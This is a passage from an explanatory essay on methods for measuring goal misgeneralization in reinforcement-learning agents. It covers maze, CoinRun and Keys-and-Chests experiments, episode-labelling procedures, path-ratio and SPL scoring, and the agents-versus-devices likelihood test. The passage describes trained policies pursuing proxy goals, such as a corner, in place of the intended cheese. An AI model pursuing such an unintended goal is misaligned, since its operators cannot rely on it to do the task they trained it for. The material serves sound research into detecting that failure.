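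Excluding levels works well when each maze has only one path between any two squares, because a program can check which objects are in the way. It also makes the same correction as the formula. Mini and colleagues kept only mazes with a decision square, and their policy reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. If the policy also reached the cheese in all 4,761 mazes that Peli screened out, its rate over all 10,000 would be 85.0%, and correcting this with b = 47.6% and u = 100% would give 71.4% again.

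Exclusion discards almost half of the mazes, and the rest aren't a random sample, because in all of them the mouse has to leave its route to the corner to get the cheese. If the policy's choice between the cheese and the corner depends on distances, as Mini and colleagues found, how often it chooses each one in these mazes may not apply to a set with a different mix of distances.

The alternative is to redesign the mazes so that contact is never forced. Ramanauskas and Şimşek changed the generator to produce mazes without dead ends, so the agent can always go around an object. They also fixed the size at 5 by 5, redrew the objects so that the policy could see them, and ended each episode at the first object touched. The first policy they trained on a yellow line still preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so forced contact and invisible lines don't fully explain the original result.

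Redesigning keeps every level, but it doesn't eliminate accidents. A mouse that *can* walk around an object may still walk over it, especially in a small maze, so the experimenter has to go back to estimating an accidental rate. When either object ends the episode, accidents affect both ends of the scale. If a mouse heading for one object steps on the other first in a share a of episodes, then b = a and u = 1 − a, and the correction becomes

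$$q = \frac{c-a}{1-2a}.$$

With a = 20%, a mouse that reaches the gem first in 68% of episodes was heading for it in 80%.

Redesign also requires training new policies, since a policy trained in the old mazes may behave differently in the new ones. Exclusion is therefore better for scoring an existing policy, and redesign is better for a new experiment, as long as the experimenter also measures *a*.

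## Sorting the episodes that fit neither goal

A policy can miss both goals for at least six reasons: it may die, get stuck, wander, pursue a goal that nobody had listed, face an unsolvable level, or receive an image that doesn't show the object. Brown and Young's null object groups all of these together, which is fine for measuring preferences, but calculating a misgeneralization rate requires separating them. Getting stuck is usually a capability failure, an unsolvable level provides no evidence about the policy, and pursuing an unlisted goal may be the kind of failure the experimenter wanted to find.

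### A decision procedure

The procedure below gives each episode the first label that fits. It starts with quick checks on the level and leaves new test runs for later.

1. Compute whether the policy could have reached each goal within the time limit. If it could reach neither, label the episode "unsolvable".
2. Look for the objects in the image that the policy received, which may differ from the one on the experimenter's screen. If an object is missing, label the episode "target not visible".
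3. If the character died, label the episode "death".
4. Compare the remaining episodes and look for a destination that the policy approaches from different starting points. If there is one, build new levels that move it. If the policy follows, label the original episodes "unlisted goal".
5. Label the rest "stuck" if the policy spent, say, the last quarter of the episode on one or two squares, and "wandering" if it kept moving.

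Step 1 is easy in a maze, where a standard algorithm can find the shortest path between any two squares. It takes more work in Keys and Chests, where Abdel Sadek and colleagues find the best possible score for a level by checking 21,600 orders of collecting keys and opening chests. In CoinRun, where jumps and moving monsters make routes hard to compute, a level could count as unsolvable if several policies trained with randomly placed coins all fail on it.

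The two goals need to be checked separately. Abdel Sadek and colleagues generate test levels for their corner maze by making each square a wall with 25% probability, and their description doesn't exempt the corner. If the corner isn't exempt, it is a wall in about a quarter of the levels, and in another 5% or so it is open but has walls on both neighbouring squares. A mouse that always headed for the corner would then fail to reach it in at least about 30% of levels. If it stopped at the nearest open square, step 5 would label it "stuck". The remedy is to clear a path to the corner and rerun the level.

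Step 2 matters a lot in the original Maze II, where shrinking the image often erases the line or the gem. In the largest mazes, which are 25 squares wide, each square becomes a patch two or three pixels across, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that even the objects that survived were only one to four coloured pixels. The lines were just as hard to see in training, so the policy may have learned a fallback for finding a goal it can't see, such as following the left-hand wall. Apparent wandering may therefore be competent search. Redrawing the object larger and rerunning the level would show whether the policy goes to it once it is visible.

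A death doesn't show which goal a policy was pursuing, because a policy heading for the coin and one heading for the end of the level can both die on the same saw. It is also weaker evidence of incompetence than it seems, since even good policies sometimes die. It is more useful to compare the death rate with the rate in training. Moving the coin changes how many obstacles the character meets before the episode ends, so comparing deaths per obstacle passed is fairer than comparing deaths per episode.

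### Capability failures at test

Langosco and colleagues' graph of their CoinRun policies shows the rate of capability failures on training levels and the rate of goal misgeneralization on test levels. It doesn't show how often the policies died or got stuck on test levels.

Suppose a policy's published results are a capability failure rate of 3% in training and a misgeneralization rate of 35% at test. The other 65% of test episodes include both successes and capability failures, and the published rates don't show how many there are of each. The policy gets the coin in 62% of test episodes if capability failures make up 3% of them, but in 45% if they make up 20%.

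For CoinRun, the gap is probably small, since moving the coin leaves the obstacles where they were. The capability failure rate could fall, because a character that touches the coin early never reaches the later obstacles. The same test recordings would give all three shares, so there is no need to guess.

The omission matters more in Maze II, where the test introduces objects that the policy has never seen. Langosco and colleagues mention that the policy occasionally gets stuck in a corner, but they don't say how often. The policy chose the gem in 89% of 102 episodes, which leaves about 11 episodes. If the 102 include stuck episodes, the policy may not have chosen the line in some of those 11.

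### Capability controls

The most common capability control is to run the same policy on levels where the two goals agree. Abdel Sadek and colleagues combined this with a check on the proxy goal. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from none to all. With ordinary training on a fixed mix, the policies did poorly on distinguishing levels unless those made up around 10% of training in the corner maze and in Keys and Chests, or 1% in the maze with a dish.

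To find out whether the poor results reflected incompetence, Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran the policies for 512 steps on 256 non-distinguishing levels and measured the intended return. They then measured the proxy return on 256 distinguishing levels. In both cheese mazes, every training method and every mix of training levels gave a high return on the non-distinguishing levels. The same was true in Keys and Chests, except for policies trained only on distinguishing levels, which had never seen a level with few keys and many chests. On the distinguishing levels, the proxy return was high where the intended return was low.

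This is good evidence that the policies as a group kept their skills and used them to pursue the proxy. It's harder to draw conclusions about single episodes, or to treat the proxy return as a percentage, since a return of 0.65 is close to perfect if the corner is unreachable in 30% of levels. The check is also weaker in Keys and Chests, where Abdel Sadek and colleagues use the average number of keys the mouse is carrying, because a mouse that wanders among ten keys will pick up several without pursuing them.

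Neither measurement tests whether the policy could have reached the cheese in the levels where it didn't. In the non-distinguishing levels of the corner maze, the cheese is always in the corner, so a policy that can only find corners would still reach it. Another experiment by Abdel Sadek and colleagues comes closer to testing this. They kept the walls and the mouse's starting square fixed and tried the cheese in 122 different positions. Some policies had blind spots, which are cheese positions where they did badly. If a mouse misses the cheese on one square but collects it further along the same corridor, it was able to walk to the square where it missed.

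Shah and colleagues judge capability more generally, by how little tuning a task takes compared with learning it from scratch. Their simplest example is a flight-booking assistant that scores each flight on its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night. If tuning means changing the weights on these three features, the assistant is capable of choosing the most expensive flight, because someone could put all the weight on cost, but not the trip with the fewest daytime flights, because no setting of the weights expresses that goal.

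To apply this to a maze policy, the experimenter could train a copy of it and a fresh network on the same levels, with the cheese at random positions. If the copy collects the cheese reliably after 1 million steps and the fresh network needs 40 million, the policy was probably capable, but if the copy needs 30 million, it probably wasn't. Shah and colleagues set no threshold, so results in between would be hard to classify.

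A policy can also pass the test even if, like the flight assistant, it lacks a feature that the task requires. A policy that navigates well but has never learned to detect cheese would still learn faster than a fresh network, because it only has to learn the detection. So passing is better evidence that the policy can navigate than that it could have recognized the intended goal.

Mini and colleagues found a way to test a maze network's navigation without retraining it. They identified parts of the network that track the cheese's position and changed the values there during a run, as if the cheese were somewhere else. This often sent the mouse to the new location. Turner, who supervised the project, estimated off the cuff that changing about 11 of 32,768 values at one layer would send the mouse to the top left of the largest mazes about 50% of the time, and to the bottom right about 14%.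 A successful edit shows that the policy can reach a place it would otherwise have ignored, but a failure could be due to either the policy or the edit.

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) describes CanTest, a tool that attributes the failures of navigation agents to particular capabilities. When CanTest detects an error in a failed run, it replaces the agent's output at that step with a correct one and lets the agent continue. If the run now succeeds, CanTest labels the error a cause of the failure. When several errors pass this test, it attributes the failure to the earliest one.

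In a goal misgeneralization experiment, the correction must not favor either goal. If a mouse heads for the corner and the experimenter turns it towards the cheese at the fork, it may well collect the cheese, but the experimenter has supplied the goal as well as the skill. It's safer to correct only moves before the fork, where the routes to the cheese and the corner are the same. If a stuck mouse then reaches either one, its problem was probably a local navigation error.

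A case study in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) shows why these controls are needed. Its policy, trained in a single layout with the goal always in the top-right corner and the lava always in the same place, gets stuck when either one moves. The case study presents this as goal misgeneralization, but getting stuck, on its own, fits a capability failure at least as well. Langosco and colleagues point out that policies trained without enough variety tend to memorize simple sequences of actions, which would fail in this way. One test would be to move only the lava. If the policy can't reach a goal that is still in the corner, "go to the corner" isn't a very good description of what it learned.

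### Incompetence inside the goal labels

A policy can be incompetent even when few of its episodes fall into the "neither" category. In a small maze, a policy that moves at random usually reaches one of the objects before time runs out, so the episode gets a goal label. Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore measured competence separately, by how long episodes lasted. In their 5-by-5 mazes, a trained policy takes 4 steps on average to reach an object, and a random one takes 96.

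They trained over 1,000 policies and tested them on more than 10 million episodes. This was practical because each training run took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor, compared with 40 hours in the original maze. In their first experiment, they trained 100 policies to reach a yellow line, changing only the seed, and tested each one on the same 1,000 new levels.

Each policy is a dot on a scatter plot. The vertical axis shows the share of episodes in which the policy reached one of the two objects first, and the horizontal axis shows the mean episode length. Because of the 20% accidental rate in these mazes, Ramanauskas and Şimşek treat 80% as a full preference. A policy at 50% could be competent with no preference between the objects or moving at random, and only the episode length distinguishes the two.

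When the choice was between a red line and a yellow gem, most policies stayed competent and strongly preferred the gem. Several had no preference but were just as competent. When the line was green, many preferred the line, though others still preferred the gem. When it was blue, some policies became less competent. So the same training procedure can produce policies with different preferences, and whether they stay competent depends partly on the objects in the test.

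A preference above 80% suggests that the policy avoids the other object, because it touches that object less often than it would by accident. Some policies trained on a red line behaved this way when the other object was a blue or green line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that these policies may perceive such lines as walls.

To study unusual behaviour, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 more policies, each from a different seed, on a white line against a black background. They tested each policy on 11 pairs of objects. Only one was highly competent and also strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Another did worse than random when both lines were pure red, green or blue, but strongly favoured purple lines. If a behaviour appears in one seed out of 512, an experiment with eight seeds has less than a 2% chance of including it.

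In a footnote, Ramanauskas and Şimşek warn that mean episode length can misrepresent a policy that works perfectly in most levels and gets stuck in the rest. With a limit of 500 steps, as in the original maze, a policy that takes 4 steps in 60% of levels and times out in the other 40% has a mean of about 202 steps. It would appear on the plot among policies that do worse than random, though its median is 4 steps. They report that this rarely happened.

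A smaller mean can be ambiguous too. A mean of 24 could come from a policy that is slow in every level, or from one that takes 4 steps in 96% of levels and times out in the other 4%. Reporting the median and the share of timeouts alongside the mean would distinguish these cases.

Episode length also reveals differences among policies that seem to wander. When both objects were invisible, some policies still reached one in 38 steps on average. Ramanauskas and Şimşek don't know how. The policies may search systematically, which covers a maze faster than moving at random. Comparing a wandering policy with a random one on the same levels would therefore help show whether it has lost its skills.

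### Finding a goal nobody listed

An experimenter can search for an unlisted goal by scoring many candidates automatically, but most known examples came from noticing odd behaviour and then building a level to test an explanation. For example, the mouse in Keys and Chests seems to pursue the keys in its inventory display. Moving the display from the top right to the bottom left would test this. If the mouse goes to the bottom left, it is pursuing the displayed keys, and if it stays in the top right, either it is attracted to the corner or it is stuck.

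The permeable-wall test in CoinRun similarly separates two explanations of one behaviour. Langosco and colleagues suspected that the wall was the goal because of the predictions made by the critic, a part of the network that predicts future reward while another part chooses actions. They compared the critic's predictions for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin in view. The predictions were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. In a typical episode with a permeable wall, the prediction peaked when the character was just to the left of the wall.

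If the policy had the same goal as the critic seemed to have, the character should have stayed at the wall or come back to it after passing through. Instead, it kept going right every time. This favours "move right" over "go to the wall" as the policy's goal. The character's failure to turn back is more informative than its passing through the wall, because pushing against a solid wall and walking through a permeable one take the same action. The experiment also shows that it is risky to infer a policy's goal from its critic, since the two can learn different proxies.

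Episodes that already have a label can also reflect an unlisted goal. In the colour and shape experiments, the goal "reach the yellow object" seemed to explain the preference for the gem, but the policies could have been responding to red or green alone. A policy receives an image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is a mixture of red and green, so a policy can detect a yellow line through the red channel, the green channel or both. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek removed the background textures and offered a red line and a green line, the policies split roughly evenly between them, though many had no strong preference.

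This suggests that some policies had learned something like "go to whatever shows up in the green channel". Such a policy would choose a yellow gem over a red line, just as one that sought yellow would. Across policies, the preference between red and green lines accounted for 56% of the variation in the preference between the gem and the red line, so the colour channel explains much of that preference but not all of it. Policies trained on a red line with a black background, which could use only one channel, still split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek have no explanation for this.

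### How the maze network's goals changed

Mini and colleagues expected their maze network to have a cheese goal and a top-right goal, and they dismissed behaviour that fitted neither as "exceptions". They later called this a mistake. They still think the network has some kind of top-right goal, but they no longer think its goals are just a combination of the two.

Mini and colleagues changed their minds partly because they began mapping the policy's behaviour across the whole maze. The policy picks its actions at random from a set of probabilities, so a single run is noisy and covers only part of the maze. They instead computed the probabilities for the mouse at every open square and drew an arrow on each one to show which way it would tend to move. With these maps, they quickly ruled out some of their ideas about the mouse's behaviour. In one maze, for example, a mouse just three squares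 from the cheese would go to the top-right corner instead.

They also ran a statistical analysis of 10,000 mazes where the mouse had to choose between the cheese and the corner. If the mouse were weighing two fixed goals, the length of the walk to each one should largely determine its choice. But the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese also mattered, even though the mouse can't walk through walls. The strongest factor was how close the cheese was to the top-right corner. The mouse would make a four-square detour for cheese in one maze but refuse a two-square one in another, where the cheese was further from the corner.

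The training setup gives another reason to doubt the simpler account. The cheese wasn't always in the corner square during this network's training, so, as Turner points out, a policy whose only goal was to reach the corner would not have maximized its training reward. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues "multiple, context-dependent goals", and that the position of the cheese affects how strongly it attracts the mouse. "Cheese when it is near the top right" predicts the mouse's choices better than "cheese" does, but an experimenter who records only whether the mouse reached the cheese or the corner would have no reason to add the former goal to the list.

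## Using the route taken as evidence of the goal

Suppose the cheese in one level of Maze I is 12 steps from the mouse's starting square, the corner is 20 steps away, and the cheese and the corner are 10 steps apart. The mouse walks straight to the corner and then to the cheese, which ends the episode after 30 steps. A rule based on the final position labels this episode "intended". A first-contact rule labels it "proxy", but it would give the same label if the mouse had reached the corner by accident after a long walk. The detour barely changes the reward. With the discount that Abdel Sadek and colleagues use, the mouse earns 0.971, compared with 0.989 for going straight to the cheese.

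The route shows that the mouse took the shortest path to the corner but a path to the cheese two and a half times as long as necessary. It can also show that a mouse touched one goal on its way to another, and it provides evidence even when an episode times out before the mouse reaches anything.

### Scoring a route for every goal

The simplest measure is the path ratio, which is the length of the shortest path to a goal divided by the length of the path the mouse took to it. In the example, the ratio is 20/20 = 1.0 for the corner and 12/30 = 0.40 for the cheese. If the experimenter computed only the ratio for the cheese, the mouse would just look inefficient.

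Research on embodied navigation, which studies robots and simulated agents that move through buildings, combines this ratio with success. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, proposed success weighted by path length (SPL). An episode in which the agent fails scores 0, and a successful one scores

$$\frac{\ell}{\max(\ell,\,p)},$$

where $\ell$ is the length of the shortest path and $p$ is the length of the path taken. SPL is the average score over all episodes, and it normally covers only the assigned goal. To compare goals, the experimenter computes it once for each candidate, with success meaning that the mouse reached that candidate and $p$ counting steps until it first did.

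Because SPL is averaged over episodes, policies that behave very differently can get the same score. A policy that goes straight to the cheese in half of its episodes and never reaches it in the others has an SPL of 0.5 for the cheese. So does one that always reaches the cheese but takes twice as many steps as necessary, perhaps because it visits the corner first. It's better to report the success rate and the distribution of path ratios separately. Anderson and colleagues suggest the distribution as a supplement to SPL.

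They also require the agent to take a special "done" action at the goal, so that stumbling on it doesn't count as success. The maze policies have no such action, and touching the cheese ends the episode. SPL therefore counts accidental successes in these mazes, and a corner-seeking mouse gets a perfect score for any cheese that lies on its way.

Per-action agreement is a finer measure: the share of moves that an optimal policy for a given goal could have made from the same squares. For each candidate goal, the experimenter finds every square's distance from the goal and counts the moves that reduce that distance.

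The experimenter also has to decide when to stop counting moves. Of the 30 moves in the example, 21 agree with the cheese (the first 11 and the last 10) and 20 agree with the corner. That gives 70% for the cheese and 67% for the corner, as if the mouse had slightly favoured the cheese. If the experimenter stops counting when the mouse first reaches either goal, the figures are 55% for the cheese and 100% for the corner. Stopping there is clearly better, because leaving the corner after reaching it isn't evidence that the mouse wasn't heading there.

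The direction of an agent's mistakes can also reveal a competing goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a language model navigated small grids one move at a time. One set of grids included a key that had no use. The model reached its assigned goal in 98.9% of runs, and 97.2% of its moves were optimal, but 75% of the moves that weren't optimal went towards the key. Labelling runs only by where they ended would miss this almost entirely. The 75% is suggestive rather than conclusive, because perhaps half of all wrong moves would approach a given object by chance.

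### Routes that end early

Arghal and colleagues stop each run in their standard grids after 1.5 times the length of the shortest path to the goal. In the cheese example, that limit would be 18 steps, so the mouse would stop two steps short of the corner and the episode would count as "neither". *Answering Without Arriving* (2026), which tests agents that navigate to objects to answer questions about them, allows three times the shortest path. That would be 36 steps, enough for the mouse to visit the corner and still get the cheese.

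SPL doesn't help with the shorter run, since it gives zero for both goals. *ObjectNav Revisited* (Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2020) lists this among SPL's known problems. An agent that travels 30 metres and stops just outside the target zone scores the same as one that never moves.

Three other measures give credit for partial progress:

- **Distance reduction** is how many steps closer to the goal the mouse is than when it started. *Answering Without Arriving* records it alongside SPL.
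- **Soft-SPL**, which *Realistic PointGoal Navigation via Auxiliary Losses and Information Bottleneck* (2021) uses, replaces success with the fraction of the distance covered. It equals $(1 - d_{\text{now}}/d_{\text{start}}) \cdot d_{\text{start}}/\max(d_{\text{start}}, p)$, where the two d's are the current and starting distances from the goal.
- **The completed-path ratio** divides the shortest path by the steps taken so far plus the shortest way to finish. It follows *Heuristic Online Goal Recognition in Continuous Domains* (2017), which compares the ideal path to each goal with the best path that includes the observed movements.

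The table applies all three to the mouse after 11 steps and after 18.

| Measure | Cheese, step 11 | Corner, step 11 | Cheese, step 18 | Corner, step 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance reduction | 11 | 11 | 4 | 18 |
| Soft-SPL | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| Completed-path ratio | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.46 | 1.0 |

By step 18, every measure favours the corner. At step 11, soft-SPL strongly favours the cheese, but only because the cheese is nearer. At that point the mouse has made exactly the moves that either goal requires, so the ties in the other two rows are correct. Soft-SPL is therefore a poor way to compare goals, though it is reasonable for comparing agents that have the same goal.

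Masters and Sardina's *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains* gives some theoretical support for using distance reduction. It shows that, for path-planning, a standard method of estimating the probability that an agent is heading for each goal needs only the agent's starting point and current location. The method therefore ignores the route the agent took between them. On its way back from the corner, the mouse crosses the same square at step 29 that it crossed at step 11, and the two goals are tied again. The experimenter should therefore compute the measure at every step and keep the whole series.

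### The decision square

In a maze without loops, the length of the shared route can be calculated from the three distances. Adding the distances from the start to each goal counts the shared part twice, and subtracting the distance between the goals removes the two separate branches. Halving the result gives a shared part of (12 + 20 − 10)/2 = 11 steps. These steps are the same for both goals, so they can't show which one the mouse is pursuing.

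*Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents using Machine Learning* (2024) uses a related quantity, worst-case distinctiveness, the largest number of steps an agent can take before its actions reveal its goal. An experimenter can compute the shared length for each level before testing and leave out levels where this length is most of the time limit.

The routes to the cheese and the corner separate at the decision square, which in the example is one step from the cheese and nine from the corner. A mouse that continues to the corner has passed up cheese beside its path, which is much stronger evidence of its goal than its 11 earlier moves. If we count only the moves between the decision square and the first goal reached, 0 of the mouse's 9 moves agree with the cheese goal and all 9 agree with the corner goal.

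Mini and colleagues used decision squares to study what predicts whether a mouse gets the cheese. They kept 5,239 of 10,000 runs, each in a different maze. They discarded mazes without a decision square and mazes with the cheese in the top-right 5-by-5 region, where it had been in training. Treating all the discarded mazes as "cheese on the way" gives an accidental rate of about 48%, which is an upper limit because some of them may have had a decision square.

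They then fitted logistic regressions, which estimate the probability of a yes-or-no outcome from one or more measurements. Of 11 measurements, six did better on their own than the 71.4% from always guessing that the mouse gets the cheese:

| Distance | Accuracy on its own |
|---|---|
| Cheese to top-right 5-by-5 region, straight line | 77.5% |
| Cheese to top-right square, straight line | 77.3% |
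| Decision square to cheese, straight line | 76.1% |
| Decision square to cheese, in steps | 75.4% |
| Cheese to top-right 5-by-5 region, in steps | 73.5% |
| Cheese to top-right square, in steps | 73.2% |

The mouse was more likely to get the cheese when any of the six distances was shorter. But many of these distances are correlated. The two between the decision square and the cheese, for example, have a correlation of 0.886. When predictors are this strongly correlated, a regression can give one of them a misleading weight or even the wrong sign.

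Mini and colleagues therefore refitted the model with all six distances on 2,000 random splits of the data and looked for weights that never changed sign. The straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square had such a weight, as did both distances from the decision square to the cheese. Dropping the distance to the top-right square lowered accuracy from 82.4% to 75.9%, but dropping either of the other two left it above 81%.

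The evidence is weakest for the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. In a second batch of 10,000 runs, dropping it did not reduce accuracy. Mini and colleagues also fitted the three-distance model to 13 networks, each trained with the cheese in a different-sized region. The straight-line distance had a negative weight in nine networks, a weight of zero in three and a positive weight in one, while the other two distances had negative weights in all 13.

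One predictor's effect turned out to be an artefact. In an earlier analysis, Mini and colleagues found that the mouse was more likely to get the cheese when the decision square was *farther* from the top-right corner, the opposite of what they expected. On its own, this distance had the expected sign, but its accuracy was 71.2%, slightly worse than always guessing "cheese". The reversed effect appeared only in combination with the other distances, and they later attributed it to overlap between the predictors.

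Even the effect of walking distance is partly ambiguous, because the policy's moves are partly random and a longer walk gives it more chances to go astray. If it had a 2% chance per step of wandering off for good, it would complete a 5-step walk 90% of the time and a 30-step walk only 55% of the time, even if it always set out for the cheese. Mini and colleagues avoided this problem in a separate experiment on 100 mazes by using the probability that the policy gave, at the decision square, to the first move towards the cheese.

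### Why an inefficient route is hard to interpret

A clumsy policy with the intended goal can get the same scores as a policy that goes to the corner first. Suppose a second mouse heads only for the cheese but keeps turning back in the shared corridor. It takes nine steps backwards and nine more to regain the ground, so it also reaches the cheese in 30 steps, and its path ratio for the cheese is 0.40. Over the whole episode, 70% of its moves agree with the cheese and 67% with the corner. All three numbers match those of the first mouse, although the second mouse never goes past the decision square towards the corner.

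Arghal and colleagues' results show how much competence can affect these scores when the goal stays the same. Their model's agreement with the optimal policy averaged 97.3% in 7-by-7 grids and 78.7% in 15-by-15 grids. The experimenter can check whether a low score reflects clumsiness by running the same policy in non-distinguishing levels of similar size. If its path ratios there are usually above 0.95, clumsiness alone is unlikely to explain a ratio of 0.40 for the cheese. If they are often around 0.40, the route is weak evidence for any goal. The formula in Masters and Sardina's *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents* (2019) similarly adjusts the confidence placed in its results when an agent moves inefficiently.

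Routes are also weaker evidence of the goal when there are several shortest ones. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' corner maze has scattered walls instead of a single path between any two squares. In a completely open grid, there are 252 shortest routes to cheese that is five squares up and five across from the mouse's starting square. If the corner is ten up and ten across from the same square, each of these routes is also the start of a shortest route to the corner, so going straight to the cheese doesn't show which goal the mouse had. About a third of the shortest routes to the corner pass through the cheese. The others stop matching any shortest route to the cheese somewhere between the sixth and tenth steps, so there is no single decision square to examine.

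In such grids, any move on a shortest route has to count as agreement when scoring each action, as Arghal and colleagues do. This makes chance agreement more likely. With four possible moves, a random policy agrees with a goal 25% of the time if only one move is optimal and 50% if two are. Agreement rates from open and maze-like grids are therefore not directly comparable.

Turning a path ratio into a label requires a cut-off, and there is no natural value for it. Batra and colleagues point out that SPL is stricter on short paths than on long ones. Two wasted steps reduce the ratio to 0.67 when the shortest path is 4 steps, but only to 0.95 when it is 40, so with a cut-off of 0.8 the first run would fail and the second would pass.

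Choosing the goal with the highest ratio avoids the cut-off but can give absurd results. Suppose the cheese is 4 steps away, the corner is 40, and the routes share their first 2 steps. A mouse that wastes 2 steps and reaches the cheese after 6 has a ratio of 4/6 = 0.67 for the cheese. The corner is another 40 steps from there, so its completed-path ratio is 40/46 = 0.87, and this method chooses the corner even though the mouse has already reached the cheese.

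Counting extra steps sensibly favors the cheese here, since the mouse has wasted 2 steps if it was heading for the cheese and 6 if it was heading for the corner. *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming* (2024) describes earlier experiments in which ratios and differences ranked goals similarly, but the two measures can disagree when one goal is much nearer than the other. Extra steps are therefore safer for comparing goals within a level, while ratios are more useful for summarizing one goal across levels with similar path lengths. Deciding how many extra steps count as strong evidence requires an assumption about how often the policy makes mistakes, and anyone using a likelihood comparison has to state that assumption explicitly.

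## Testing whether behaviour looks like an agent or a fixed device

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses a likelihood comparison to decide whether a system is pursuing any goal at all. One hypothesis is that the system is an agent, which picks actions that serve some goal. The other is that it is a device, which follows a fixed rule from inputs to outputs, such as "turn right when there is a wall ahead". The comparison favours the hypothesis under which the observed moves are more probable.

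The approach builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining a system by its mechanics and explaining it by its beliefs and desires. Mechanics works better for a falling stone, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why the stone follows a parabola. Beliefs and desires work better for the network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo. The network only reacts to the board, but a mechanical description of it would be a huge list of weights, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot. Calling a system an agent therefore means that a goal describes it better than its mechanics do. Every trained policy is a fixed rule from inputs to outputs, so the method can't test what is inside the network.

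### The two mixtures

The experimenter usually doesn't know which goal or which rule to test, so Orseau and colleagues average over many of each. Let τ be a trajectory, the sequence of observations and actions in an episode. The agent mixture and the device mixture are

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R}\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)\,p(\tau\mid R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d}\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)\,p(\tau\mid d),$$

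where R ranges over goals and d over rules. The weights η are priors, which express how plausible each goal or rule is before anyone looks at the behaviour. If "agent" and "device" each start with probability ½, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent}\mid\tau)=\frac{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)+p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)}.$$

Computing p(τ | R) requires a model of how an agent with goal R behaves. Orseau and colleagues use an ε-greedy model, in which the agent takes an optimal action with probability 1 − ε and one of the other actions with probability ε. Since nobody knows ε in advance, they average over all values from 0 to 1 with equal weight. Suppose there are four actions, exactly one of them is optimal at each step, and $T_+$ of the T moves are optimal. The average is then

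$$p(\tau\mid R)=\frac{1}{(T+1)\binom{T}{T_+}}\left(\frac{1}{3}\right)^{T-T_+}.$$

Their devices operate in a gridworld, a small map of squares. A device reacts only to its last action and the type of square directly ahead. With four actions and six types of square, there are 24 situations and about 280 trillion possible rules. Devices can also make random errors.

Orseau and colleagues moved a triangle around this gridworld themselves, with four coloured balloons as the candidate goals. The table gives the negative logarithm of each mixture's probability, so lower numbers mean better predictions. A gap of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7, and a gap of 10 by about 22,000.

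| Behaviour | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

The fourth trajectory has a path ratio of only 0.55, but the method still classifies it as an agent by a wide margin. This is an advantage over a fixed cut-off on path ratios, because the method tests whether some device predicts the clumsy route better than an agent model does.

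### From agents to goal misgeneralization

Langosco and colleagues turned this comparison into a formal definition. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its test reward is low and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ holds on average over its test trajectories. A posterior over goals then shows which goal the policy seems to pursue:

$$\eta_{\text{agt}}(R\mid\tau)\propto p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R).$$

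Unlike Friedl and colleagues' definition, this one doesn't require optimality, so a policy that makes some mistakes can still count as an agent.

To check the definition, Orseau computed both mixtures in a 20-by-20 gridworld. The candidate goals were all the accessible squares, including the one that held the intended goal, with equal prior weight. The devices again saw only the square ahead. The test fixed a start square s and a goal square g and used four types of trajectory:

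- **In-distribution:** The intended goal is at g, and the trajectory takes a shortest path there from a random square.
- **Goal misgeneralization:** The intended goal is at a random square, but the trajectory still takes a shortest path to g.
- **Capability failure:** The intended goal is at g. The trajectory starts at a random square and moves at random for 50 steps, but if it crosses the shortest path from s to g, it follows that path to g.
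- **Robust:** The intended goal is at a random square, and the trajectory takes a shortest path to it.

| Trajectory | −log p(agent mixture) | −log p(device mixture) | P(agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

(The rounded entries 72 and 69 would give 0.047. A posterior of 0.0674 corresponds to a gap of about 2.6.)

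The formula separates the capability failure from the other three, as intended. It gives the same 0.9999 to the misgeneralizing and robust trajectories, so the test reward or the posterior over goals is needed to tell those apart. The size of the log-probabilities doesn't measure agency. The first two types are both generated as a shortest path from a random square to g, so the difference between 5.7 and 14.1 presumably comes from features of the particular paths, such as their lengths.

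A program, rather than a trained network, generated all four types of trajectory. Langosco and colleagues designed the second type to match what their maze policies did, but a real policy may pause, get stuck near the corner or navigate well in only part of the maze. The test is good evidence that the definition handles clear cases correctly, but it provides little evidence about unclear cases, where experimenters need help.

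Even the capability failure is less informative than it looks, because the device mixture predicted the trajectory no better than chance and the agent mixture did slightly worse. Fifty uniformly random moves among four actions have a negative log-probability of 50 × ln 4 = 69.3, almost exactly the device mixture's 69. On Orseau and colleagues' random trajectory, chance would score 138.6, better than either mixture. Their method gives that trajectory a 92% probability of being a device only because "neither" isn't an option. With uniformly random movement as a third hypothesis and equal priors, the posteriors would be about 95% random, 5% device and 0.4% agent. Adding this hypothesis takes no extra effort and seems clearly worthwhile.

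### Six moves towards the corner

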